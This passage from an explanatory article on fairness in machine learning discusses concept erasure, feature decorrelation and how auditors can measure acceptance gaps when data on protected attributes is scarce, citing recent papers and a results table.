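*A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (Pal, 2026) similarly compares fairness methods for graph neural networks, which learn from networks such as social media connections. Pal ranks the methods by the Boolean degree of the subgroups they can handle, from 1 for three of them to at least 4 for Pal's own. The ranking is tentative because the proofs are informal and the experiments cover a single dataset.

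### Erasing an attribute from a representation

Many models first turn a person's data into a list of numbers, called a representation. Concept erasure changes that list so that it no longer reveals the protected attribute. If it succeeded completely, every decision rule based on the changed list would satisfy parity in that population.

The best-understood methods guard only against linear predictors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes two of them. One repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction the classifier relies on. Another, LEACE, calculates a single projection that provably prevents any linear predictor from recovering the attribute, but nonlinear predictors can still recover it.

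Linear erasure can leave a protected attribute recoverable for the same reason that XOR passes at order 1. If the attribute is the XOR of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither bit is correlated with it. A linear eraser therefore has nothing to remove, but a neural network trained on both bits could still recover the attribute.

Methods aimed at nonlinear predictors have had mixed success. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that adversarial training and kernel extensions of linear erasure, which first map the data into a nonlinear space, fail to remove the attribute fully. It describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

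*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method designed to capture nonlinear dependence. The method removes the attribute gradually, so the researchers can measure how much useful information is lost along the way. It gave a better trade-off between removing the attribute and keeping useful information than earlier methods did. Less useful information was lost with representations from more capable models, which separate the attribute from other information more cleanly.

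Some loss is unavoidable if the attribute is related to the information the model needs. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that general erasure techniques often lose a significant amount of useful information, and derives conditions the data must meet for perfect erasure to be possible.

Even when perfect erasure makes a representation independent of the attribute, the representation can still reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the true outcome. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves that this must happen if the outcome is related to the attribute and the representation is still useful for predicting the outcome. The same thing happens with decisions in the earlier example of 200 loan applicants. The careful selection satisfied parity, and it accepted 50 of the 60 men who would repay and all 40 of the women who would. Anyone who learns that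 a rejected applicant would have repaid therefore knows that the applicant is a man.

The guarantees for linear erasure also apply only to the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, estimation error can leave some linear dependence, so the lender should test the result on separate records, using both linear and nonlinear predictors.

### Decorrelating the features

Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, estimate how much accuracy a lender would lose by making its features reveal nothing about the attribute. They use "decorrelation" to mean full independence, which requires the features to have the same joint distribution in both groups.

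The experiments use three datasets, on income, law students and the Dutch census. For each, a generator is trained to produce a million synthetic people, who are sorted into 256 cells of people with similar features. The next step is to find a table of probabilities for moving people from one cell to another. The table must make the two groups' distributions match and preserve any fairness constraints the original classifier satisfied, while keeping the decisions as accurate as possible.

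They measure the difference between the groups by adding up, over all cells, the absolute difference between the groups' shares. Half of this total is the largest acceptance gap that any rule based on the cells could have. The table shows the results when the mapping treats both groups alike and the decisions satisfy parity and equal accuracy for the two groups:

| Data | Largest possible gap before | Largest possible gap after | Accuracy lost |
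|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 46 points | 0 | 0.7 points |
| Dutch census | 28 points | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Law students | 49 points | 0 | 2.6 points |

For most combinations of fairness constraints, the loss was around 2 points or less. This is low partly because Lazri and colleagues compare the result with a classifier that already satisfied the constraints, so the last column excludes the accuracy lost by imposing them. Imposing them can reduce accuracy more when the classifier cannot use the attribute. When the constraints were equal accuracy and equal false positive rates, losing access to the attribute reduced accuracy by 3% in the income data and 10% in the law data.

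The mapping is also random, so two applicants with identical features may fall in different cells and get different decisions. Because the results come from synthetic people in 256 cells, a lender would have to check whether they hold for its own applicants.

### Data on the protected attribute

Most of these methods need people's protected attributes. An auditor needs them to calculate group rates, an adversary needs them as training labels, and an erasure method needs them to find what to remove. Even the mapping in Lazri and colleagues' method that treats both groups alike depends on a measurement of how the groups' features differ.

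No statistical technique can entirely avoid the need for information about the protected attribute. If a lender accepts half of its applicants and nobody has any information about their sex, the accepted applicants might all be men, all be women, or be evenly mixed, so the gap in acceptance rates between men and women could be anywhere from zero to 100 percentage points.

The law can make sensitive data hard to obtain. Lazri and colleagues note that US financial institutions generally may not request or consider a loan applicant's race but must show that they do not discriminate. In a common arrangement the paper describes, a compliance team holds the sensitive data, and a separate team builds the models without being able to see or deduce that data. The compliance team could run the audit or transform the features before passing them to the modeling team.

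Some methods, such as Lee and colleagues' penalty, use the attribute in training but not when the model makes a decision. This matters in the European Union, where insurers may not set prices by gender. By contrast, a lender that sets a different cutoff for each group has to know every applicant's group.

A lender with no records of applicants' protected attributes can ask a random sample of applicants to volunteer them. For a single attribute that splits applicants evenly, about 3,100 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point gap in approval rates, if the applicants who answer are typical of those who don't.

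The auditor can also estimate the attribute from names and addresses. Suppose the two groups are the same size, the estimate is wrong for 10% of each, and within each group the errors are unrelated to the decisions. The measured gap is then 80% of the true gap, so the auditor can correct it by dividing by 0.8. But if the lender's decisions also depend on names or neighbourhoods, the errors will be related to the decisions, and the corrected gap can be badly wrong.

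Flipping a protected input and estimating Walsh coefficients from random truth-table rows require no data about people, but neither test can detect a gap between groups that comes from proxies.

A lender can also reduce acceptance gaps it cannot measure by reversing a random quarter of its decisions, as in the earlier example of randomized response. This halves every gap, including those for groups that nobody has defined.
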